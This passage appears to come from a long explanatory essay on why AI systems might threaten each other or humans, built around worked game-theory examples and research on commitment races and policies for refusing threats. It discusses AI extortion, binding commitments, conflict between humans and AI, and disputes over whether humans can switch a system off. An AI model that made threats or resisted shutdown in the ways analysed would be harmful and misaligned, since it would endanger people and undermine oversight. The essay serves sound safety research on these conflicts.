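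Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that problems of this kind make conflict especially likely between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein points out that scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into chances of winning a war, that developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal, and that humans and AI systems have never fought. Each side might also bluff, and a bluff may work better when nobody has a good estimate of what AI systems can do.

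In Goldstein's account, war becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If one side believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will refuse any share below 64%, and if the other believes it has a 60% chance, it will refuse any share below 48%. These minimum shares add up to 112%, so no split is acceptable to both sides.

Some of Goldstein's reasons for expecting disagreement conflict with full rationality as Fearon defines it. Goldstein suggests that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, and that humans may be overconfident. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so he attributes differences in analysis to bounded rationality. Differences in analysis and overconfidence may still matter in practice,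 but they would matter less as both sides became better at reasoning. Better reasoning would not reduce Alice's 45%, because she and Bob already reason perfectly.

Goldstein also argues that if an AI system is becoming more powerful, people can't be confident that it will honour an agreement once it is strong enough to demand more. A dispute over whether humans can switch a system off is particularly hard to settle, because any concession changes how much power each side has in the next dispute. Goldstein adds that wars between humans and AI systems may escalate further than wars between humans. States have limited their wars by respecting conspicuous boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, but AI systems may have no territory or civilians of their own.

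These arguments apply less clearly to threats between AI systems. Two systems with similar designs might analyse evidence in similar ways and inspect each other more easily than humans can. But they could also gain power quickly and at different rates. If Bob expects Alice to be much stronger next year, he has less reason to believe that giving in to her now will prevent further demands.

### Why capable systems might still fight

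Clifton and colleagues separate conflicts that better commitment and disclosure could prevent, such as Alice's with Bob, from those they could not. They identify two barriers that might stop AGIs from preventing even the first kind. First, strategic pressure might make it risky to adopt technology for cooperation early on, when several AI systems or projects are gaining power at the same time. For instance, a developer that opened its system to inspection before its rivals did would give away information and get none in return. Second, there may be fundamental computational limits on how well systems can commit themselves and prove things to each other.

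Making the systems obedient may not be enough either. Clifton and colleagues describe conditions under which AGIs trying to do what their overseers want could still end up in conflicts the overseers would not endorse. If Alice's overseers told her to gain as much as she could from Bob, she would demand 45 and harm him 45% of the time, which they might not have foreseen.

They name miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences as causes that commitment and disclosure alone can't remove. Miscoordination can happen when two systems bind themselves to incompatible demands, each without knowing what the other has done. To illustrate conflict-prone preferences, suppose Alice would gain 10 from harming Bob instead of losing 10. This would no longer be a threat in the usual sense, but the same calculation gives a best demand of 55 and an execution rate of 55%. Even with full information, she would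 still harm the one target in ten who would lose less than 10. If Bob would lose only 5, for example, he would pay at most 5 to avoid the harm, and Alice would gain more by harming him.

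## Two AI systems that commit before seeing each other's commitments

In most of the examples so far, Alice made a demand and Bob answered it. Two AI systems with claims on the same resource might instead each commit to a demand in advance, and learn only afterward that the demands are incompatible. This could happen even if each knew exactly what the other wanted and how much harm it could bear.

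### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that AI systems could have strong reasons to bind themselves as early as possible. His argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. But if someone else makes a credible threat first, they give in unless the damage to their reputation would be worse than the harm from resisting.

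When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. Kokotajlo gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

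Both systems would do better if they learned about each other before committing. But each gains by committing early, so each commits sooner, and after less thought, than would otherwise make sense. Even a system wiser than humans might make its most important commitments while it still knew little.

Committing "early" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of which agent acts first in time. A system that works out what a rival will demand before settling its own demand is like a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel and has to swerve. Thinking carefully about rivals can therefore be a disadvantage.

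A system can also make many commitments at once by switching to a decision theory that follows whatever policy looked best in advance. Its policy would then reflect what it believed when it switched, including any mistakes. Kokotajlo once resolved to make decisions this way and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to commit to the threat.

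### Two definitions of bullying

Kokotajlo's main example involves two AGIs that want to protect themselves. Each thinks for a while about game theory, then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival standard of fairness. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and are locked into all-out war.

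The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can recommend very different splits. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of computing power, every unit is worth the same to whoever gets it, and Alice has no use for more than 50. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Alice could hope for 50 and Bob for 100, so each gets two thirds of that, which is about 33 for her and 67 for him. If Alice follows Nash and Bob follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, she demands 50 and he demands 67. Each then sees the other as demanding 17 units too many, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

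Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems could fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to go early would lead them to commit before they had thought of everything. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but he argues that an AGI could bind itself more easily than a human, by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. It might be harder to retaliate against, and it might care less about its reputation if it didn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would prey on weakness. Humans do fight costly wars, especially where no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo does not claim that AGIs would clash by default, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

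### Earlier models of incompatible demands

In economics, Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled a similar problem, in which two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. If their demands conflict, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Crawford found that the bargainers can typically avoid disagreement when commitments are likely to hold, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when commitments are unlikely enough to hold.

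Dutta gives a simpler version in which backing down either costs nothing or costs more than the whole prize is worth. Suppose the prize is 100, and each bargainer has a 20% chance of facing the high cost, which would leave it stuck with its demand. In one equilibrium, each demands 60. They fail to agree only if both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time, and each receives 48 on average instead of the 50 it would get from an even split.

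Even weak commitments can lead to conflict. Suppose both bargainers plan to demand 50, and Alice considers asking for 55 instead. If she is stuck with her demand and Bob is not, which happens 16% of the time, she gets 5 more. If neither is stuck, which happens 64% of the time, they split the difference and she gets 2.5 more. Together, these cases give her an average gain of 2.4. If both are stuck, which happens 4% of the time, she loses 50, for an average loss of 2. She therefore does better by asking for more, and Bob can reason in the same way. Dutta proves that in this version every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if the chance of being stuck is below one half.

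Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result. In their model, two bargainers, Alice and Bob, can each give up a small amount to use a device that binds them to their demand with some probability and otherwise makes them back down. If the device is not perfectly reliable, both use it to demand everything, and they clash whenever both devices work. With devices that work 90% of the time, they clash in 81% of encounters. Demanding everything makes sense for each because they expect the other to do the same. If Bob's device works, Alice gets nothing whether or not she has committed, but if his fails and hers works, she gets the whole prize.

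Dutta doubts the model's assumption that a device might force a bargainer to back down whatever the other does. Devices that stop a bargainer from backing down are easier to imagine, and if Alice saw that Bob was giving in, she would want to stick to her demand. Dutta also reaches a more hopeful result when the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the prize. If both bargainers face the same cost, and learn it almost exactly after making their demands, they never disagree in equilibrium. The greedier Alice's demand is, the less Bob gains by giving in, so the more likely he is to hold out.

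In all these models, parties that clash lose only the prize. But carrying out threats would leave them worse off than if they had never met, which gives them more reason to be careful. A clash might also be temporary. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), bargainers initially commit to incompatible offers, but commitments lapse at random moments, and the two sides agree once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

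### A demand for 60 or 40

Each party's best demand depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each locks in a demand for either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for. If both demand 60, both carry out their threats, and each ends up 100 worse off than if they had never met.

| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 60 |
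|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 40 | Alice +40, Bob +40 | Alice +40, Bob +60 |
| Alice demands 60 | Alice +60, Bob +40 | Alice −100, Bob −100 |

Alice always gets 40 if she demands 40. Suppose she thinks Bob will demand 60 with probability *p*. Demanding 60 then gives her, on average,

60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 60 − 160*p*.

This is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 12.5%.

The game has two equilibria in which the parties never clash. In each, one party demands 60 and the other 40, but the parties prefer different equilibria and the rules don't determine which one they play. In a third equilibrium, each party demands 60 with probability 12.5%. Both are then indifferent between the two demands, and their beliefs are calibrated. They clash in 0.125² of encounters, or about 1.6%. If we count only demands for 60 as threats, the execution rate is 12.5%, because one in eight such demands meets another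 demand for 60.

Suppose instead that both systems put the probability that the other will demand 60 at 10%, which is 2.5 percentage points below the threshold. Each expects to gain 44 by demanding 60, so both do, and they clash. If both had put the probability at 15%, each would have expected only 36 from demanding 60. Both would have demanded 40, avoiding a clash but leaving 20 units unclaimed. Their beliefs are wrong in both cases, but a difference of five percentage points determines whether they reach the worst outcome or a peaceful one.

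When systems' estimates differ, the frequency of clashes depends on how many systems are too optimistic. If 30% of systems put the probability below 12.5%, those systems demand 60, and the 9% of encounters in which both sides do so end in a clash. Identical systems all fall on the same side of the threshold. Two copies of one model that both estimated 10% would always clash, unless they took into account that they were bound to choose alike. Whether capable systems would reason that way is disputed.

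If each party loses 1,940 in a clash instead of 100, demanding 60 is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1%. In the equilibrium with calibrated beliefs, they clash in one encounter in 10,000, and the average harm to each party falls from about 1.6 per encounter to about 0.2. Harsher threats reduce the harm here, as long as beliefs are accurate, whereas they increased the harm Alice did when she didn't know Bob's breaking point. But if both parties put *p* at half a percent, they both demand 60 and each loses 1,940.

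### Why looking first may not help

Alice and Bob clash in this example because they choose blindly. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lets each of its two systems choose a program, which is a bargaining procedure that can take the other's procedure as input. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before bargaining begins, each system can also bind itself to part of a program, take more time to prepare, and open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to. Bargaining starts once each knows which program the other has chosen.

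With these tools, Bob might avoid a clash by checking Alice's program before choosing his own. He could demand 40 if she would demand 60, and 60 if she would demand 40. But *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lets a program respond to whether the other system looked before it committed. If Bob looked, Alice can expect that he did so to adjust to her demand, so she has a reason to demand more from him.

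Suppose Bob expects Alice to demand 60 from 80% of the systems that look first but only 5% of those that commit without looking. If he looks, he never clashes with her and gets 60 − 20 × 0.8 = 44 on average. If he demands 60 without looking, he gets 60 − 160 × 0.05 = 52 on average, so he prefers to do that and accept a 5% risk of a clash. If Alice reasons the same way about him, both demand 60 without looking.

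Bob could instead choose a program that checks whether the demands conflict and lowers his own if they do. This gives Alice the same incentive as before. If her program can detect that his will always yield, it can demand 60 and be sure of getting it. If Bob thinks programs like hers are common, he may choose one that never yields, which risks conflict if Alice has done the same.

Alice can also defend herself by avoiding information. If Bob would commit to a high demand only in the hope of influencing her, she can discourage him by showing that she won't see his commitment. She might close her channel until she can commit to a more sophisticated program. This resembles a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. But Bob might close his channel for the same reason, and the two could still make incompatible commitments.

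A clash is not inevitable here. If Bob thinks Alice will make the same demand whether or not he looks, he should look, because he can then choose the best reply to her demand without giving anything up. In the 60/40 example, committing blindly to 60 is better only if Alice is less than an eighth as likely to demand 60 from a blind rival as from one who looked. Whether this holds depends on Bob's beliefs about Alice, as in the simpler game.

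### Why the beliefs might be wrong

Game theorists would normally use the equilibrium to predict how often the parties clash, which gives a rate of 1.6% in the 60/40 example. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes neither an equilibrium nor calibrated beliefs about commitments. One reason to doubt both is that two systems able to make complicated conditional commitments can choose from a huge number of programs, so each has a lot to be uncertain about. Each also has an incentive not to learn more about the other, because a system that learned enough to play an equilibrium might end up in one that favored the other side.

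The more unusual and important a bargain is, the less relevant experience Alice has for predicting what Bob will do. His past choices reflected his beliefs at the time, which he may have revised since, and he may have made many of them in disputes with lower stakes or under a stronger legal authority. It is unclear how she should extrapolate from these to a dispute over, say, a large share of space. In some formal results, rational players who learn from repeated play come close to equilibrium, but Alice needs to know what Bob will do in the dispute she faces now.

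Alice might also try to predict Bob by asking what she would do in his position. This works if all rational systems reason alike. But systems could differ in how they model a situation or which facts they treat as relevant without making any clear mistake. It seems more likely that there would be several groups of similar systems, and that a system could predict others in its own group much better than systems outside it.

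Uncertainty about preferences is easier to build into a theory than uncertainty about programs, because Bob chooses his program partly by guessing what Alice will choose. He doesn't choose how much he stands to lose, which is why game theorists can solve cases like the last section's.

People often depart from equilibrium even in simple games, but this doesn't always lead to conflict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people bargained over 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves simultaneously to a minimum share.

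Any pair of minimum shares that added up to exactly 12 euros could be an equilibrium, as long as the proposer's was at least 2. Both players mostly committed to about half, although Chlaß and Miettinen argue that proposers should not commit, since they could wait and take whatever the responder's commitment left, and that responders should therefore commit to 10 euros. In later rounds, the players secured almost all the available gains, whereas rejections remained frequent in the ordinary game without commitments.

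This suggests that a shared sense of fairness can prevent most clashes even when both sides commit blindly. But an equal split of 12 euros is easy to identify, the players had practised against a series of strangers, and a failure cost them only a few euros. The two AGIs with different definitions of bullying also cared about fairness, but they clashed because their standards gave different answers. That is more likely when the parties place different values on what they are dividing.

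Dropping the assumption of equilibrium does not show that clashes would be common. In the 60/40 example, the systems that put the probability at 15% never clash. Without calibrated beliefs, the clash rate could be anything from zero to 100%, so the equilibrium figure of 1.6% is no longer a forecast. Large losses from a clash would make cautious systems ask for less, but would not prevent a clash between two systems that were each wrongly confident that the other would yield.

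### Are races a mistake?

Some critics think that only badly designed agents would race to commit first. Committing first helps only if the other party responds by giving in. If Bob refuses unfair demands often enough that Alice does no better by making them, she gains nothing by committing early. On this view, sufficiently intelligent systems would all recognize this, so none would race.

Kokotajlo's argument covers only agents that take existing commitments as given, so the critics may be right about wiser systems. But it is unclear whether we would build such systems. On standard accounts of rational choice, an agent should make the best reply to whatever others have done. An AI system might learn this rule from its developers or its training, since it works well in most situations, and might already be in a race to commit first by the time it could change how it decides.

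A policy of refusal also deters Alice only if she considers it before she commits. If she has already locked in a demand for 60, Bob's refusal causes the clash. She may also have had the same idea and bound herself to refuse 40 so that systems like Bob learn to ask for less. Each would then be waiting for the other to respond to its policy. The critics' solution also requires the parties to have compatible ideas of what is unfair.

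Many systems would probably have some defence against exploitation, which helps. A system that expects more than one rival in eight to stand firm at 60 does better to demand 40. Aggressive commitments are attractive only to a system that expects most rivals to give in, so commitment races would be less of a problem if systems knew that most others resisted pressure. But systems built to resist pressure would also refuse to back down if they disagreed about what counts as pressure.

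### Giving the steering wheel time to come back

If the danger comes from committing too quickly, one remedy is to make every commitment provisional at first. In one proposed protocol, parties record their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain network or an international body. After publishing a commitment, a party has a fixed period, say one minute, to decide whether to withdraw it. The party submits its final decision in encrypted form before the period ends, and everyone learns the decision afterwards.

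Suppose Alice publishes a demand for 60 and Bob publishes his own a second later, before he has seen hers. Without the protocol, they would clash. The protocol lets whoever published later make their final decision depend on the earlier party's decision, but not the other way round. Bob can therefore submit "withdraw my demand if Alice keeps hers" and settle for 40. He could also insist on 60 and hope that Alice backs down, but since both know who came first, withdrawing if she keeps her demand is fairly clearly the safe choice.

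The encryption prevents a second race, in which each party tries to be the first to prove that it will not withdraw. If Alice could prove this after ten seconds, she would have committed early. The rules therefore allow anyone who learns a party's decision before the deadline to cancel that party's commitment, so Alice would risk losing hers if she told Bob what she had decided.

The protocol lets the slower party back down and avoid a clash, though publishing first is still an advantage. It also gives both sides time to notice a conflict between complicated commitments that they may have missed when making them.

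However, the shared system works only if the parties prefer it to other ways of committing, and a party that expects to win commitment races has little reason to join. Parties could also cheat, for example by publicly instructing a trusted agent to submit a particular decision for them, so that others believe before the deadline that they will make that decision. The protocol would not have helped the two AGIs that defined bullying differently. They bound themselves years before they met, so a waiting period of a minute, or even a month, would have ended long before either learned of the other.

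### Softening the clash

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, mainly argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would have no need to hurry to commit. A system loses a commitment race when it learns of a rival's commitment before making its own, and it can delay learning this by not simulating the rival. It could think for as long as it liked about what to demand, commit, and only then look at the rival's commitment. If both sides did this, neither would gain by making extreme threats, because the other would already have bound itself not to give in.

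Its author became less confident within days. In an update on 13 April, the author noted that the argument needs both parties to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining each other in too much detail, and gave the solution a 75% chance of working. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Bob refuses unfair demands but makes an exception for Alice if she locked in her demand before she could have known about the exception. It can't encourage her to lock in a high demand, since she didn't know about it, and it saves Bob from a clash. But if everybody makes this exception, the systems that locked in high demands out of ignorance do best, and the race may start again.

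After the retreat, the essay still defends its proposal for limiting the damage when two demands overlap slightly. Suppose Alice and Bob each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose a few points each but avoid a war.

The extra half point matters because if Bob destroyed only what Alice took above 49%, she could demand 70% at no risk to herself. She would get 70% if he happened to ask for 30%, and would still keep 49% if he didn't. With the extra punishment, she loses more the further she overreaches.

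In the 60/40 example, this rule leaves each party with 20 when both demand 60, instead of leaving them 100 worse off. The systems that wrongly put the probability at 10% would still clash, but both would gain. However, demanding 60 is now the better choice whenever the other party is less than 50% likely to do the same. In the equilibrium with calibrated beliefs, each demands 60 half the time, and the share of encounters that end in a clash rises from 1.6% to 25%. Each clash destroys 60 of the 100 units, but the only harm to either party is losing part of the prize.

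That may be a good trade for someone worried about suffering, but a remedy that made clashes less harmful without encouraging more of them would be better. Finding one is one aim of research on safe Pareto improvements. The rule also protects Alice only if Bob has adopted something like it. If he has already committed to doing her 100 units of harm whenever their demands conflict, her own restraint doesn't reduce that harm.

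## A target that gives in only with a fixed probability

So far, Bob has usually decided whether to pay by comparing the payment with the harm, and Alice's threats work because she knows this. Some writers argue that a better reasoner would instead respond in whatever way gives Alice no reason to make threats. If most capable systems reasoned like this, threats would not be worth making, so few systems would make them and even fewer would have to carry one out.

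The simplest policy of this kind is never to give in, but it harms the target whenever it fails to deter a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, worked out a milder policy in which the target gives in as often as it can without making the threat worthwhile for the threatener.

### Unfair offers

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything will be offered $1. One who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer no reason to offer less, but gets nothing if the proposer does so anyway.

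Yudkowsky's responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better with a fair one. Suppose the two are splitting $10. A proposer who offers $4 would keep $6, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 from a fair split. If the offer is $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

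The responder gets about $3.33 on average from an offer of $4, while one that always refused $4 would get nothing. Other rules also make $5 the best offer, but they lose more money to rejections. For instance, a responder that accepted each offer with a probability equal to the share offered would reject $4 six times in ten, and even $5 half the time.

Yudkowsky presents the rule through a story about children dividing jellychips. A child whose offer fails doesn't take it as a punishment, because everyone knows the rule gives nobody a reason to exaggerate what they think is fair. Players who honestly disagree by a dollar about what is fair would still reach a deal about five times in six.

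### Swerving 97% of the time

The same rule works for threats. Suppose the threatener would get *F* from a fair bargain and *G* if the target gives in, and would lose *C* by carrying out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *q*, the threat is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. This is less than *F* whenever

*q* < (*F* + *C*)/(*G* + *C*).

In one game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average gain of 2. If one driver commits to going straight instead, the other should swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or 97.1%, so that the committed driver expects to gain slightly less than 2. The committed driver then carries out the threat about 2.9% of the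 time.

The target loses about 3.8 on average against such a driver, compared with 1 if it always swerves and 100 if it never swerves. It accepts the extra loss of 2.8 to deter threats, and incurs it only if someone makes the threat despite the policy.

The execution rate is so low because going straight yields at most 3 more than the coin toss, and a small chance of losing 100 is enough to cancel that gain, though the payoffs in extortion are different.

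### Extortion

Suppose Alice demands 45 from Bob and threatens an action that would make her lose 10 and him lose 80. A fair bargain would give her nothing, since she has no other claim on him. Her threat is unprofitable on average if Bob concedes less than 10 times in 55, or about 18% of the time. Anyone who threatens him anyway will have to carry out the threat at least 82% of the time.

| Alice's cost of carrying out the threat | Most often Bob can concede | Execution rate if she threatens anyway |
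|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 50 | 53% | 47% |
| 200 | 82% | 18% |

The less Alice would lose by carrying out her threat, the higher Bob's probability of refusing has to be. This matters for AI systems because they might be able to do a lot of harm while losing little themselves. If Bob doesn't know how much Alice would lose, he has to allow for the possibility that she would lose very little. Under one version of the proposal, a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should never give in.

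The formula doesn't include the harm to Bob, so if Alice threatened him with a loss of 800 instead of 80, he would still have to refuse 82% of the time. She gains nothing by making her threats harsher, but if she makes the harsher threat anyway and carries it out, she does ten times as much harm.

Suppose Bob deals with 100 systems that could threaten him, and his policy deters all but one. That one carries out 82% of its threats, so executions happen in 0.82% of encounters. When Alice didn't know Bob's breaking point, she made the same demand of everyone and carried out 45% of her threats. Compared with that case, Bob's policy almost doubles the share of threats that are carried out but cuts the number of executions by a factor of 55.

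If Alice instead knows Bob's breaking point and he always pays, nobody gets hurt, but he hands over 45 in every encounter. With the policy, he loses about 74 on average each time someone threatens him, so he is better off than if he always paid as long as fewer than about 61% of potential threateners persist. Someone who cared only about preventing the harm might still prefer that he pay. If one potential threatener in 100 is undeterred, the policy leads to an average of 0.65 units of harm per encounter, while always paying leads to none.

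### Why Bob would stick to the policy

Once Alice has made her threat, Bob would lose 45 by paying and 80 by refusing. He can no longer deter her from making it, so under causal decision theory he should pay unless he has bound himself not to. He therefore needs a commitment as much as she does.

Other decision theories recommend refusing even without a commitment, and a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100 and offer nothing in return. On tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Paying after you see heads loses you $100, but before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth $450 on average.

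An "updateless" agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed. Logical decision theory gives similar advice. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure matters, including in other agents' predictions. By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse Alice most of the time, because he receives fewer threats if his policy is to refuse.

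### Threateners who persist

Like any policy of refusal, Bob's can't deter someone who has already committed to a threat. Supporters say Bob should treat such a threatener like any other, and should refuse even a threat written on a stone as often as one made by a person, because otherwise people would throw more such stones at him.

Critics point out that everyone swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards their car. If Bob gives way to boulders, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or to send a representative with no power to negotiate, as some companies do with customer service staff. Supporters answer that Bob should swerve if the boulder rolled down the hill by itself, but not if somebody pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve.

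To follow this advice, Bob has to know the boulder's history, and he may have only seconds to find out.

Alice might also doubt that Bob will follow his policy. If he concedes 18% of the time, her threat is worth 0.18 × 45 − 0.82 × 10 = −0.1 to her, so she is almost indifferent. If she thinks he will actually concede 20% of the time, the threat is worth +1 and she makes it.

Suppose she knows Bob's stated policy but thinks there is some chance that he is bluffing and would pay. If the policy is to concede 18% of the time, a 1% chance of a bluff is enough for her to threaten him. If it is to concede 10% of the time, she needs to think the chance is above 9%, and if it is never to concede, above 18%. The largest concession rate that works in theory is therefore a poor choice in practice. A firmer policy is safer, but a threatener who ignores it will have to carry out a larger share of her threats.

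If nobody could check Bob's decision procedure, it would be reasonable to doubt that he would follow it. When a random draw told him to refuse, he would save 35 by secretly ignoring it and paying. Human negotiators would have another problem, because the public might object to a leader who left lives to a random draw. A supporter of the policy suggested that publishing a record of past responses might serve the same purpose as a public draw.

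### Threats and promises

If Bob refuses every demand that comes with a warning, he will soon be in trouble. For example, a mortgage lender warns borrowers that it will repossess their houses if they don't pay. The supporters count this as a promise, because the lender is better off repossessing the house than letting the borrower stay for free. It is like Schelling's example of someone who says he will fight if attacked. Refusing to pay doesn't discourage such lenders, so the borrower loses the house.

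Supporters decide what counts as a threat by asking why the other party would follow through. A landlord is threatening tenants if he would leave the flat empty and evicts only to make them pay, but not if he evicts them to rent the flat to someone else. Supporters also count it as a threat if someone changes their own preferences, or creates an agent with different ones, so that they or the agent will actually want to do the harm.

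The line between a threat and a promise is hard to draw in practice, partly because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a lender could recover 75 by repossessing a house, or 80 by letting the borrower pay less. Repossession is better for the lender than receiving nothing, so it looks like a promise. But it is worse than the reduced payments, so a lender that insists on it may be trying to make other borrowers pay in full, which looks like a threat. Criminal punishment raises a similar question. Some supporters think that threatening punishment only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A critic replied that a state has good reason to punish people anyway, as an example to others.

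Each party may think the other is the one making the threat. For example, two drivers in Chicken may both refuse to give in. One announces that he is going straight. The other proposes a coin toss and says she will crash into him if he refuses. He sees her warning as a threat that she makes only because she expects him to respond to it, so he ignores it and accelerates. She sees his announcement the same way.

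They may also agree about what a threat is but disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example of two AGIs that defined bullying differently, Alice demanded 50 units of computing power and Bob thought she was entitled to 33. If a fight would cost each of them 100, Bob's rule would have him concede slightly less than 89% of the time. They would fight in about 11% of such disputes, even though neither was trying to exploit the other. This is much better than always fighting, but it only works if Bob can concede, and in the original story both AGIs had already bound themselves to fight.

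### Whether capable systems would all reason this way

The argument that there would be few threats requires both a good policy for Bob and potential threateners who respond to it in the right way. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that there is no strong reason to expect them to respond this way. He discusses "the Fair Policy", which is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He says this policy would solve the problem only if almost all capable agents adopted it or those that didn't chose their best reply to it.

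DiGiovanni doubts that threateners would choose their best reply. Bob doesn't let his policy depend on Alice's, because she could then exploit him. Alice may refuse to let hers depend on his for the same reason. She might reason that many agents will comply with an unconditional demand, so she should make a large one. In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested that an agent could see from the other's source code that it would refuse a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same argument, since the other side can see that commitment too.

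Some other factor would have to break this symmetry between targets and threateners. Cooperation among targets might do so, but one critic of the probabilistic policy thinks other asymmetries may favour threateners.

The other possibility is that almost everyone adopts the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni argues that if systems have to commit before they can communicate, this requires them to use nearly the same decision procedure and to realize that their choices are linked. Sharing a decision theory would not be enough, since two systems that follow the same theory can still model a dispute differently.

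Even highly capable systems may not settle on the same way of bargaining, because how well each way works depends on who is on the other side. A system that had mostly met rivals who gave in would learn different habits from one that had mostly met rivals who fought. Systems might also face their first important dispute before they are extremely capable.

It is also unclear whether competition would favour logical decision theory. DiGiovanni points out that an agent following causal decision theory can commit to refusing threats if others will see the commitment and therefore not threaten the agent. Competition rewards having a policy that others can see and respond to, not acting as if others had seen it when they hadn't. He adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train systems by rewarding them, favour causal behaviour in problems where the theories disagree.

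A reader objected that if causal agents commit to everything a logical agent would do, they are in effect logical agents and would avoid the same bargaining problems. DiGiovanni replied that causal agents would make such commitments only where doing so influenced others, and that even a true logical agent would have no guarantee that its rivals would also choose the Fair Policy.

DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. He doesn't expect unfair demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands, which makes unfair ones riskier. He objects to the confidence that some people place in particular arguments. He also thinks it would be a mistake to train an AI system to follow the Fair Policy without other safeguards.

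### What updateless agents would still disagree about

An updateless agent can avoid some careless commitments. Suppose Alice never considered a standard of fairness that Bob uses. When she learns about it, she can ask what she would have committed to had she known, and act on that. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent conflicts that arise because an agent overlooked something, provided that Alice can reason this way and others can tell that she does.

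However, an updateless agent deliberately ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. Two updateless agents can therefore still clash, like the systems in the 60/40 example, if each started out believing that the other would yield.

Defenders of updatelessness object that a sensible agent never has to fear information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then do what its past self would have wanted in that situation. Critics accept this but reply that the past self still had to decide whether the agent's later choices should depend on what it learned. If they do, the agent can avoid a crash, but rivals can exploit it. Ignoring what it learned prevents that, but the agent may crash. No rule settles this for all beliefs, so agents with different beliefs will settle it differently.

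This disagreement bears on whether greater intelligence would help. One critic uses an analogy from the board game Go to dispute the common assumption that a superintelligence could solve any coordination problem humans can imagine solving. A system that keeps improving at Go will eventually beat every human, but it won't find it any easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter bargainers find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than the other side. The analogy doesn't show which effect is larger, and the same critic allows that simple precautions might work very well.

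Competition might favour either approach. An agent that always acts on its original beliefs takes a large risk, because it does well if its rivals back down and badly if they don't. An agent that adjusts to its rivals survives but may lose resources to those that exploit it.

### Meeting in the middle

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to make disagreements about fairness less destructive. Each side lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides, but the side that wrote the list loses more. In one example, a side moves from 100 for each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then to 96 and 98. If both sides do this, they should meet at an outcome that loses a little value but is far better than a fight. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of what is fair.

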